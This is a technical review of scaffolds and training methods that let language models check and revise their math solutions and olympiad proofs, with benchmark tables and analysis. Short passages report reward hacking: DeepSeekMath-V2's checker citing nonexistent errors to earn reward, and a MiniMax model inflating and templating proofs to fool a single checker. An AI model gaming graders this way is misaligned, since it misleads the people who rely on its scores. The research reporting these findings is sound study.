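| Method and model | Untrained, first answer | Trained, first answer | Trained, after revision | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
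|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6 | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| SPOC, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| S2R, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 82.4 | 84.4 | 13.6 | 1.0 |
| S2R, Qwen2-7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 65.4 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| PAG, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 8 to 22 | under 9 |

The rates for SPOC count all first solutions, including those its check accepted. The rates for PAG are upper bounds, because its check sends only 8.8% of correct solutions to revision, so revision can't spoil more than that. The net gain of 3.0 points then limits how many wrong solutions revision can have fixed.

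Excluding the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training raised first-answer accuracy by 7 to 9 points, and revision then added 2 to 6. The trained models fix between a tenth and a fifth of their wrong answers and spoil very few correct ones. Working out how much of this is due to training also requires the untrained model's rates, which only Kumar and colleagues report in full. Ma and colleagues give the rates after supervised training, which isolates only the effect of reinforcement learning. In Qwen2-7B, reinforcement learning barely changed the number of fixes (from 43 to 45) but cut the number of spoiled answers from 24 to 16.

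The other papers leave more questions unanswered. Jiao and colleagues give scores before and after revision, but report the rates only for training problems. Chen and colleagues measure answers and verdicts but not revision.

The formula for long-run accuracy can be wrong when it uses rates from only one round. With SPOC's rates, the formula gives 76%, but SPOC's accuracy stayed at 61% because its check had accepted most of the remaining wrong solutions. Kumar and colleagues trained SCoRe for a single revision and warn that later ones may be less effective. Jiang and colleagues found that training with four attempts instead of two raised accuracy after eight attempts by about one point.

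With all of these methods, models learn least from the hardest problems. SPOC and Chen and colleagues' method discard every problem on which all sampled answers are wrong, and before reinforcement learning Ma and colleagues also removed problems that were far too hard. GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group is wrong. A model can therefore practise revision only on problems it already solves some of the time. The pentagon problem, which the 8B model never solved in a single pass, would have dropped out of training.

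## Loops for written olympiad proofs

A scaffold can't take a majority vote over olympiad proofs, so a model has to judge which draft to submit. If it wrongly passes that draft, the flawed proof becomes the final answer.

False passes matter most on hard problems, where few drafts are correct. Suppose a check rejects 30% of correct proofs and passes 10% of wrong ones. If 20% of the drafts are correct, about 64% of those that pass are correct. If only 2% are correct, that share falls to 12.5%, and cutting the false-pass rate to 1% raises it to 59%. Writing more drafts doesn't change these shares, because the numbers of correct and wrong proofs that pass grow in the same proportion.

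A model can also compare candidate proofs instead of scoring each one alone. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tested both methods with budgets of millions of tokens and found that combining them worked best. Reinforcement learning raised the checkers' scores on proofs but did not make them better at picking out correct final answers. This suggests that they often reward an argument for looking like a proof.

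### Training QED-Nano on proofs

Qu and colleagues released QED-Nano, their 4-billion-parameter model for olympiad proofs, in early 2026. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking and collected about 5,000 proof problems from forums and competition archives. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem.

In one of these problems, each term of a sequence is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a constant, and the task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats. The marking scheme gives one point for a suitable bound on the number of divisors, four for showing that the sequence stays bounded and two for concluding that it must repeat. A solution that assumes boundedness without proving it gets no points for the conclusion.

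In the first training stage, the 4B model learned to reproduce proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model, had written for these problems. Training on 4,300 proofs, one per problem, worked better than training on all 7,500, so the team continued from that version.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. No program can mark a proof, so GPT-OSS-20B scored each attempt against the marking scheme. The model being trained made 16 attempts per problem, enough that only 2 to 3% of problems had no successful attempt. The team had already removed problems that the original model always failed or solved at least 70% of the time.

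On 438 solutions that people had marked, the grader's scores were off by about 1.2 points out of seven on average, after adjusting for how strict it was on each problem. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a grader that is equally too strict or too generous on all of them does not affect the comparison.

Length was a bigger difficulty. Early in reinforcement learning, around 60% of attempts hit the token limit because the model had learned to ramble through imitation. A single score also gives little information about which parts of a 50,000-token attempt were good. The team therefore trained the model on shorter segments joined by summaries, using a method called Reasoning Cache.

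### Reasoning in segments

Reasoning Cache alternates between two kinds of call:

```
summary = empty
repeat for a fixed number of turns:
    reasoning = model(problem, summary)
    summary   = model(problem, reasoning, summary)
return the last reasoning
```

The summary is one or two paragraphs long and records the approaches tried and the conclusions reached. The scaffold then discards the reasoning. It has no separate checking step, but the next call often does some checking. In one example, the problem is to find a set of square numbers that together use each nonzero digit once and have the smallest possible sum. The summary gives the squares of 1, 3, 5, 6 and 28 as a proposed answer, and the next call begins by testing it.

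During training, the program stores summaries and can start an attempt from any of them. Each attempt stays short, even when it builds on several earlier turns. The method relies on models being better at working from a summary of an earlier attempt than at solving the problem from scratch.

In *Reasoning Cache*, a 4B model trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens per segment improved from 40% to nearly 70% on problems from the November 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament when its total budget grew to 512,000 tokens. On IMO-AnswerBench, it improved from 41% at 16,000 tokens to 58% at 256,000. Decoding in segments with summaries also made better use of extra tokens than self-checking or self-refinement did, probably because a summary can keep failed approaches and partial results that a polished solution leaves out.

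Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano with three turns. The two models trained with and without Reasoning Cache did about equally well in a single turn, but the one trained with it improved much more over later turns.

### What each scaffold costs

Qu and colleagues tried five scaffolds on early versions of the model. A loop like Huang and Yang's helped only modestly, as did a scaffold from the open model Nomos. The Nomos scaffold writes many proofs, checks each once and picks one without revising any. Reasoning Cache and two scaffolds that combine many parallel proofs with revision helped more.

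The DeepSeekMath scaffold keeps a pool of proofs:

1. The model writes several proofs and checks each one several times.
2. The program ranks the proofs by their average score.
3. The model revises the best ones, with some of the checks' reports in the prompt.
4. The new proofs join the pool, and the process repeats.
5. The program returns the proof with the highest score from any round.

A revision that makes a proof worse does little harm here, because the old version stays in the pool.

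In Recursive Self-Aggregation, the model writes a set of solutions, then writes a new set of the same size from prompts that each include a few randomly chosen earlier solutions. The method doesn't score proofs between rounds. The original version picks its final answer at random from the last set. Qu and colleagues replaced that random choice with a knockout tournament in which a model compares proofs two at a time.

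These are the results on IMO-ProofBench:

| Scaffold | Score (%) | Average tokens per problem | Tokens relative to a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 40.0 | 93,690 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning Cache, three turns | 44.0 | 237,379 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeekMath | 54.0 | 1,605,879 | 17.1 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 56.9 | 2,045,764 | 21.8 |

Recursive Self-Aggregation's lead of 2.9 points over the DeepSeekMath scaffold is smaller than the 5.9-point spread that Qu and colleagues report for its score, so the two are about level. The table doesn't include the fair comparison at equal compute, which would be to generate 17 or 22 times as many independent proofs and then run a tournament. The Nomos scaffold's modest result suggests that selection alone would not have been enough, but that test was preliminary and did not match token counts.

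Running more turns of Reasoning Cache might be a less compute-intensive option. On ProofBench, the model scored 40.0% after three turns, 42.4% after five and 54.0% after seven, which took about 579,000 tokens. These figures are hard to interpret because the model's reported single-pass score there is 44.9%, higher than its scores after three and five turns.

The best scaffold for proofs can lower scores when only the final answer counts. On IMO-AnswerBench, the DeepSeekMath scaffold lowered QED-Nano's score from 66.3% to 58.3%, but raised GPT-OSS-20B's by 8.3 points. Its prompts tell the model to reject solutions that skip details, and QED-Nano replaced correct but sketchy solutions with wrong ones that looked more rigorous.

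### A person's marks on 14 problems

Gemini 3 Pro graded all the proofs behind these scores. As a check, an experienced member of Qu and colleagues' team marked QED-Nano's proofs for 14 problems, both from a single pass and from the DeepSeekMath scaffold. The marks differed on nine problems:

| Problem | Single pass | With scaffold | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing functions with g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x | 1 | 6 | Avoided a false recurrence |
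| Polynomial identity | 4 | 7 | Covered a missing case |
| Integer solutions of 20ᵃ + b⁴ = 2024ᶜ | 0 | 7 | Single pass repeated one line until it ran out |
| Proof that four points form a rhombus | 0 | 7 | Repaired the algebra |
| Inequality for numbers with product 1 | 6 | 0 | Relied on a false claim about a function |
| IMO 2025, Problem 2 | 6 | 0 | Made errors in a long calculation |
| IMO 2025, Problem 3 | 1 | 2 | Little progress in either |
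| IMO 2025, Problem 4 | 0 | 5 | Found most of a proof |
| IMO 2025, Problem 5 | 0 | 7 | Found a complete proof |

Over all 14 problems, the human evaluator's total rose from 32 to 55 out of 98 points, so AI grading alone does not explain the scaffold's gain. For the rhombus proof, however, the evaluator trusted the AI grader instead of checking the long calculation. The evaluator marked only the DeepSeekMath scaffold, so the 56.9% for Recursive Self-Aggregation is based only on Gemini's grades.

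Both losses involved false passes. In the inequality proof, the model applied a theorem that requires a convex function to arctanh, which is not convex on the whole interval. It computed the first derivative, called it the second and concluded that the function was convex. The model missed the error in its own checks. In the IMO proof, the model used the letter D for a point, then for a constant, and later treated the square of D as equal to that constant. Gemini gave the proof seven points, and the human grader gave it none.

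Revision mostly repaired drafts that were already close to a proof and did not help when the whole approach was wrong. On a problem about dividing cupcakes fairly, both versions relied on an advanced theorem that doesn't apply, and both scored zero. On IMO 2025 Problem 1, both gave a wrong answer.

### Larger models that learned to check

The DeepSeekMath scaffold is named after DeepSeekMath-V2, the model that supplied QED-Nano's training proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained the model to check proofs before training it to write them. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, ½ or 1, and the model received more reward the closer its score was to theirs.

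This left a loophole, because the model could correctly give a bad proof a low score while citing errors that weren't there. The team therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the reward by its score. The second checker's average score for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The model then learned to write a proof and an assessment of it. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward and the assessment for 0.24. A wrong proof that scores 0 earns up to 0.24 if the assessment marks it as wrong, but nothing if the assessment rates it perfect. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found the flaws.

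Shao and colleagues tested revision on 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist, with 32 runs per problem. A run ended when the model gave its own proof a perfect score or reached the iteration limit. The average proof score rose substantially as the limit increased from one iteration to eight. For each problem, the proof that the model itself rated highest scored much higher than the average of the 32 runs. But the team graded the proofs with its own checker, the same kind that had supplied the training rewards, so a revised proof with errors the checker missed could count as an improvement.

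In a larger search, the model started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It could then produce 512 revisions per iteration for up to 16 iterations, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that the proofs solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

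Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 used a similar search with a much smaller model. The model is a mixture of experts, with 30 billion parameters but only about 3 billion active for each token. It needs the memory of a 30B model but does about as much arithmetic per token as a 3B one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 35 of 42 points on IMO 2025, exactly the cutoff for a gold medal. A co-author who had won IMO gold marked five of the solutions. An AI model graded the solution to Problem 2 because its long coordinate calculation was hard for a person to verify, so the medal depends on the seven points the AI awarded.

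Five rounds of that search raised the model's score on the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench from 40.7% to 53.4%, again with an AI grader. Yang, Liu and colleagues also compared AI grading with human grading on DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the advanced problems. The proofs scored 73.8% when they averaged the AI grader's marks, against 61.9% from human experts. A stricter way of combining the AI grader's marks gave 57.7%, and they used this stricter method to score their own model.

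*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M3, a general-purpose model, scored 35 points on IMO 2025 and 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad with the loop. Without it, the same model scored 27 and 26, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex. The paper's summary does not give the model's size.

The MaxProof search is smaller than DeepSeek's. It typically starts with 32 proofs and checks each one four times. In every round, the model takes four promising proofs and writes two revisions of each, one that repairs it locally and one that tries a new approach. The search can stop early only when two proofs have passed all their checks, since one perfect score could be a false pass. A tournament then picks the winner, though in some cases it passed over a better proof in the pool.

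*MaxProof*, MiniMax's own article on the system, also describes what happened when an earlier model trained against a single checker. The share of proofs with a high training score that an independent grader marked low rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters and converged on the same headings and opening phrases. For M3, MiniMax used several checkers and took the lowest score, accepting that this would reject some good proofs.

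### The blind spot at IMO 2026

Nvidia officially entered the 2026 olympiad with three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and activates 55 billion per token. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which began by generating 384 proofs per problem using eight different prompts. Two specialist versions, one trained on worked examples and the other with reinforcement learning, each checked every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 checks.

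They tested this rule on 300 proofs from a development set, using a jury of three large models from other companies as the standard:

| Checkers | Passes required | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Correct proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| Reinforcement learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| Worked-example version | 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Both specialists | 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
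| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |

Even when the check rejects four correct proofs out of five, those proofs stay in the pool, where the model can revise them or submit one if nothing better turns up. Accepting a wrong proof is worse because it ends the search.

The official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one above the gold cutoff. It solved Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 completely and earned one point on each of the other two. Three of the four complete proofs came from the first round, before any revision, and the proof for Problem 2 came from the second. The run used about 2.3 billion tokens.

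At the deadline, the system's own checks put its score at about 32, and the outside jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards also gave about 32. The human graders' score was about two points lower, entirely because they refused credit that the models had given on Problems 3 and 6. The overestimate is small, but it is worrying that models from four companies all made it.

In a starker case from the development set, a proof relied on a false symmetry argument and a counterexample refuted its answer. All three Nvidia versions gave it full marks in all eight of their checks. The outside jury gave it zero, so models from other companies catch some errors that repeated checks by related models miss.

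After the deadline, the search continued on Problem 6 and found a better proof in the eighth round. Independent mathematicians, who did not have access to the official marking scheme, gave it four points out of seven.

Moshkov and colleagues also have some evidence on whether revising beats writing fresh proofs. On their 30 development problems, the reinforcement learning version's accepted proofs earned 87 of 210 points with a first batch of 128 proofs and 92 with a first batch of 256. In another experiment with the same version, a second round of 128 revised proofs raised the points from 47 to 82. The gain from revising was much larger, but the two gains aren't directly comparable because the second experiment had a much stricter acceptance rule, which left more correct proofs for later rounds to get accepted.

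In Nvidia's tests, combining several proofs in one revision, as Recursive Self-Aggregation does, led to accepted proofs for 22 of 47 problems, the same number as revising one proof at a time. Discarding weak drafts early was harmful. When three quick checks per draft decided which ones to keep, they discarded the draft that had led to the eventual proof on 44% of the problems.

### What a small model owes to a large one

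QED-Nano's scores (in percent) after each stage show where its ability came from:

| Version | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitating the 685B model | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With Recursive Self-Aggregation | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all of the single-pass gain came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added only half a point. It added 10 points or more on the other two benchmarks. The scaffold then added 9 to 18 points, with the 4B model writing, revising and selecting the proofs itself.

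Qu and colleagues didn't report how the original Qwen model does with the same scaffolds, so it isn't clear how much of the last gain depends on the training. The human grader found that the original model often argued in circles or generalized from a few examples. A loop can do little if most drafts have these flaws. The 4B model in *Reasoning Cache* improved over many turns without a larger model's proofs to imitate, but its tests required only final answers.

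On IMO-ProofBench, QED-Nano with its scaffold scores within a point of DeepSeekMath-V2's 57.9%, but the small model uses about 2 million tokens per problem, while the large model's score is without a search. With its own search, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 80.2% from human graders. On the six problems of IMO 2025, a human grader gave QED-Nano with the DeepSeekMath scaffold a total of 14 out of 42 points, far below Nemotron-Cascade 2's 35.

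Nemotron-Cascade 2 also depended on a large teacher. Its training included 816,000 examples of writing and checking proofs, all from a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Even Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter specialist was trained on a DeepSeek model's proofs and checks, and MiniMax used outside models to score M3's proofs during training. So far, small models have been shown to run a proof loop on their own, but not to learn to write and check proofs without a much larger teacher.

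## Whether one long pass can replace the loop

QED-Nano's best scaffold uses about 22 times as many tokens as a single pass. The extra tokens would be unnecessary if one long call could do the same work. Reasoning models already check and revise in their chain of thought, and a developer can try to train a model to carry out a scaffold's whole procedure there. Ordinary single-pass training has also improved. VibeThinker-3B averages 91.4% on AIME 2025 in one pass, whereas the 8B model in the 80-round experiment averaged 83.4% after its last round.

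### Checks inside a single pass

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model to find every line in a chain of thought that states an answer to the problem, then compared the first stated answer with the final one. The table shows the accuracy of both (in percent) for four of their eight models, with average token counts for AIME 2025.

| Model | AIME 2024, first | AIME 2024, final | AIME 2025, first | AIME 2025, final | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
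|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3 | 52.1 | 33.8 | 35.4 | 9,085 | 991 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 72.5 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 67.9 | 13,437 | 1,910 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 12,254 | 3,705 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76.2 | 77.9 | 66.2 | 68.8 | 11,897 | 2,568 |

The last row is the model that Liu and colleagues ran for 80 rounds. Continuing to reason after its first answer, within the same pass, raised its score by 1.7 points on AIME 2024 and 2.6 on AIME 2025. The loop raised it by 6.5 and 9.0 points but needed 160 further calls, so the gain within the pass is small but takes little compute by comparison.

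A single pass gives a model few chances to repair a wrong answer. This model stated three or four answers per AIME pass, including repeats. The team had trained two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on long solutions. When these models gave a wrong answer, their next attempt was correct 4 to 6% of the time. At a rate of 5%, two or three more attempts would repair 10 to 14% of wrong first answers, and a few correct ones would become wrong. The repair rate was about the same whether none or all of the training solutions contained a successful repair.

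These counts leave out everything before the first answer, including any algebra slips the model fixes along the way. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at intermediate results too. They had GPT-5 label the steps in passes by four models, including Qwen3-8B, on the AIME and two easier benchmarks. Between 85 and 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. At that rate, a pass that rechecks 30 results would still correct between one and five of them. The team also built a tool that cuts a recheck short when similar past rechecks had found no error. It saved up to 20.3% of tokens at about the same accuracy, which means many of the rechecks were unnecessary.

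*ARBOR* (2026) reports that, on search puzzles, models that checked an invalid step approved it 49% of the time in planning tasks, 57% in a number game and 89% in logic grids. Checks can therefore miss errors within a single pass as well as between calls.

It is less clear whether continuing to think does harm. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026, not the team behind PAG) found that when Qwen3-8B produced several solutions in one pass on AIME 2025, later solutions replaced a correct first one with a wrong one nearly three times as often as they corrected a wrong one. Yet in the table, the same model gains 2.9 points on the same exam. The two studies probably count different things, since a model can derive a wrong alternative and still return to its first answer at the end.

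In their other experiment, the team interrupted Qwen3-8B with a message that there was an error early in its reasoning. During the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. During later solutions, it changed the wording but kept the faulty logic in 64.2% of cases and refused to change anything in 31.1%. If this holds for competition problems, it is a reason to end the pass and start a new call.

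Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, found a similar pattern in 6,000 passes by Qwen3-8B, 100 on each problem of AIME 2024 and 2025. They scored each line of reasoning for how strongly it retracted or redid earlier work. Correct passes usually had their first moderate reversal earlier. On the 2024 problems, it came after about 2,000 words, compared with 3,000 in wrong passes. In the last twentieth of a pass, 4 to 5% of lines in correct passes were reversals, compared with 21 to 25% in wrong ones. Hard problems would produce both more reversals and more wrong answers, so this doesn't show that late revision causes errors. A scaffold could still use a cluster of late reversals as a signal to abandon a pass.

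Counting words such as "wait" would be a poor substitute for that signal. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) blocked those words in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the models still checked their work. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's accuracy rose slightly, from 21.6% to 23.4%, while the 1.5B model's fell from 15.1% to 10.1%.

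Some evidence also favors revising inside a pass. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models recovered from errors 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as ordinary instruction-trained models on reasoning-heavy benchmarks. In an experiment from *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a program let a model answer, then added the word "Wait" and had it continue, for several rounds. The success rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100% on some problems, but fell or stayed the same on others, as also happens in loops.

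### Training a model on a scaffold's transcripts

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether a model can learn to do a scaffold's work itself. Their teacher was a model with a scaffold around it. They saved the text of all the teacher's calls and trained a second model, the student, to write such a transcript in one pass.

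The scaffold, Branching from *Algorithmic Thinking Theory*, arranges calls in a tree. The calls at the bottom each solve the problem independently, and each call above them reads a few solutions from the level below and writes a new one. The call at the top gives the answer. With four branches at each point and three levels of merging, a tree takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls. No call is assigned to check solutions, so Branching resembles Recursive Self-Aggregation more than a check-and-revise loop.

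Gai and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off. They collected transcripts on 1,500 competition problems and trained a student on those that ended in a correct answer. On 500 other problems, the original model solved about 31% alone and 43.6% with 85 calls. The student levelled off near 36%, keeping about 40% of the gain. Students trained on small trees of calls recovered most of their teacher's gain. As the trees grew, the teacher kept improving but the student did not, and students trained on trees three levels deep collapsed.

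Other changes to training did little. More transcripts, longer training and different mixtures of ordinary solutions never brought the student up to the teacher's level. The team had used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Enlarging that set gained only 2.2 points, and training every parameter was no better. A 4B student did overtake the 1.7B teacher, but this is weak evidence that it learned the scaffold's procedure, because a 4B model is a better solver before any training and the tests of training settings used a tree of only four calls.

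The experiment also doesn't compare the scaffold with a majority vote over 85 independent solutions, which might account for much of the 12-point gain. Thinking mode was off, so the 31% understates what the model can do in a single call with a long chain of thought.

The same gap appeared when the team trained tiny models from scratch on much simpler tasks. These included writing a string of 64 correctly nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box through a grid. Students the same size as the teacher performed well below it, however much they trained. Students with more parameters came closer to the teacher and in some settings passed it. But in these tasks the scaffold has help from outside the model, such as a verifier that estimates whether the current position can still lead to a valid solution. A student has to learn to make the verifier's estimates as well as to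 search.

### Single steps and whole paths

Gai and colleagues explain the gap with a result from complexity theory. It concerns a set of dots with one-way arrows between some of them. Each dot is a state that a solution can be in, and each arrow is a valid step. A model can check whether an arrow leads from one given dot to another by looking up one entry in a table. It is much harder to determine whether any chain of arrows leads from the start to the target, because the chain may be long and each step depends on where the last one ended.

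A simple program can answer the hard question by asking only easy ones:

1. Put the start on a list of reached dots.
2. Ask the model which arrows lead from the newest dots on the list to dots that are not yet on it.
3. Add the dots those arrows lead to, and repeat until a round adds nothing.
4. A path exists if the target is on the list.

With 100 dots, this takes at most 10,000 questions. The program records which dots have been reached, so the model never has to work out how the whole graph connects.

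A student without the program receives the entire table and has to decide whether there is a path. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer does one round of parallel computation. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, the problems such a network can solve in one step belong to a class called TC⁰. Path-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no network with a fixed number of layers can solve path-finding in one step on graphs of every size.

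Writing a short chain of thought doesn't let the student compute anything that a somewhat larger network of nearly the same depth couldn't compute directly. Suppose the chain can have 2 log₂ n symbols, each a 0 or a 1, for an input of length n. For n = 1,000, that is 20 symbols and about a million possible chains. In general there are about n² chains, few enough for one parallel computation to test them all at once and accept if any is valid. The same argument holds for any fixed alphabet and any fixed multiple of log n.

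The theorem rules out replacing a scaffold with one pass only under certain conditions. It assumes an unproved conjecture, a number of layers that stays fixed as problems grow, and a chain of thought so short that doubling the problem's size adds only a few tokens. It also concerns solving every possible graph, so a student could still do well on most. The theorem hardly applies to a reasoning model that writes 50,000 tokens about a competition problem.

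The team's experiment on longer chains supports this reading. A three-layer model evaluated arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, modulo 11. When it wrote out only the first few steps before answering, it did far worse than the same model in a scaffold that sampled 16 candidates for each step and used a perfect check to choose among them. When it learned to write out 19 or all 20 steps, it matched the scaffold without any outside check.

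In a sense, a long pass is already a loop, because the same network runs once per token and uses the text so far as its memory. The theorem therefore separates long step-by-step computation from short computation, and a single pass can do either. Unlike a long pass, a scaffold has a program that keeps exact records, and it can do more work than fits in the context window because it discards text between calls.

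Gai and colleagues tested Branching with QED-Nano on 300 medium-difficulty proof problems from the model's reinforcement learning set, grading the results with GPT-OSS-20B. Trees of five to seven calls did not clearly improve on a single proof, though each problem had only one run, so the test may have missed a modest benefit. A tree of 40 calls did clearly improve on a single proof, but its transcript was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's context window of 262,000, so the team didn't train a student on it.

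### A 3B model that needs less help

Single-pass models have also made considerable progress without copying scaffolds. To train VibeThinker-3B, Xu and colleagues had strong teacher models solve each new training problem several times and used the majority answer as the key. This provides the benefit of voting through the training data instead of at test time. The student then learned from complete solutions, and a later stage used only hard problems with solutions of at least 5,000 tokens.

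When the team began reinforcement learning with a tight length limit, the model learned to cut its reasoning short, and raising the limit later didn't fully undo this. They therefore allowed 64,000 tokens from the start. A later stage trimmed redundant reasoning by giving shorter correct solutions slightly more reward. If two correct solutions take 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, their rewards become 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1 each, and wrong solutions still get 0.

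On AIME 2026, the resulting model's single-pass score of 94.3% rises to 97.1% with a method called Claim-Level Reliability Assessment, which adds checking at test time but no revision. The model writes 32 solutions and extracts from each one the five claims that its argument most depends on. It then tries to refute or confirm every claim and gives each a 1 or a 0. A solution's weight is the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power:

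| Claims that pass | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the solution | 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The answer with the largest total weight wins. Suppose 20 solutions agree on a wrong answer and 10 on the correct one. If the check finds one bad claim in each wrong solution and none in the correct ones, the wrong answer's total is about 6.6 and the correct answer's is 10, so the correct answer wins with half as many votes. If the check misses the bad claims, all solutions count equally and the wrong answer wins.

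Reading five claims also takes much less compute than reading a whole chain of thought. The 32 solutions still require 32 passes, and Sebastian Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* sensibly recommends keeping the higher score separate from the single-pass score.

The last column below is the share of the single-pass errors that the method removed. BruMO is a contest run by Brown University.

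| Benchmark | Single pass (%) | With claim checks (%) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BruMO 2025 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 62% |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 57% |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 49% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 80.6 | 18% |

The gain on AIME 2026 is less than one problem out of 30, but so few problems were left to solve that this is weak evidence of how much checking helps. On IMO-AnswerBench, which has far more room for improvement, the method fixed about 17 of 400 problems and left 78 wrong. It can't find an answer that is missing from all 32 solutions, because it never revises them. Both gains are measured against a single pass, so they include any gain from a plain majority vote over the same solutions. Voting alone added about six points on the AIME for the 8B model of Liu and colleagues.

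Nobody seems to have run VibeThinker-3B in a check-and-revise loop, so it is unclear whether revision could solve any of those 78 problems. QED-Nano's scaffold, which writes new solutions from old ones, removed 28% of that model's errors on IMO-AnswerBench. This raised its score to 76.5%, about what VibeThinker-3B scores in a single pass. On written proofs, however, no model of that size has yet matched the scaffold's gain in a single pass.
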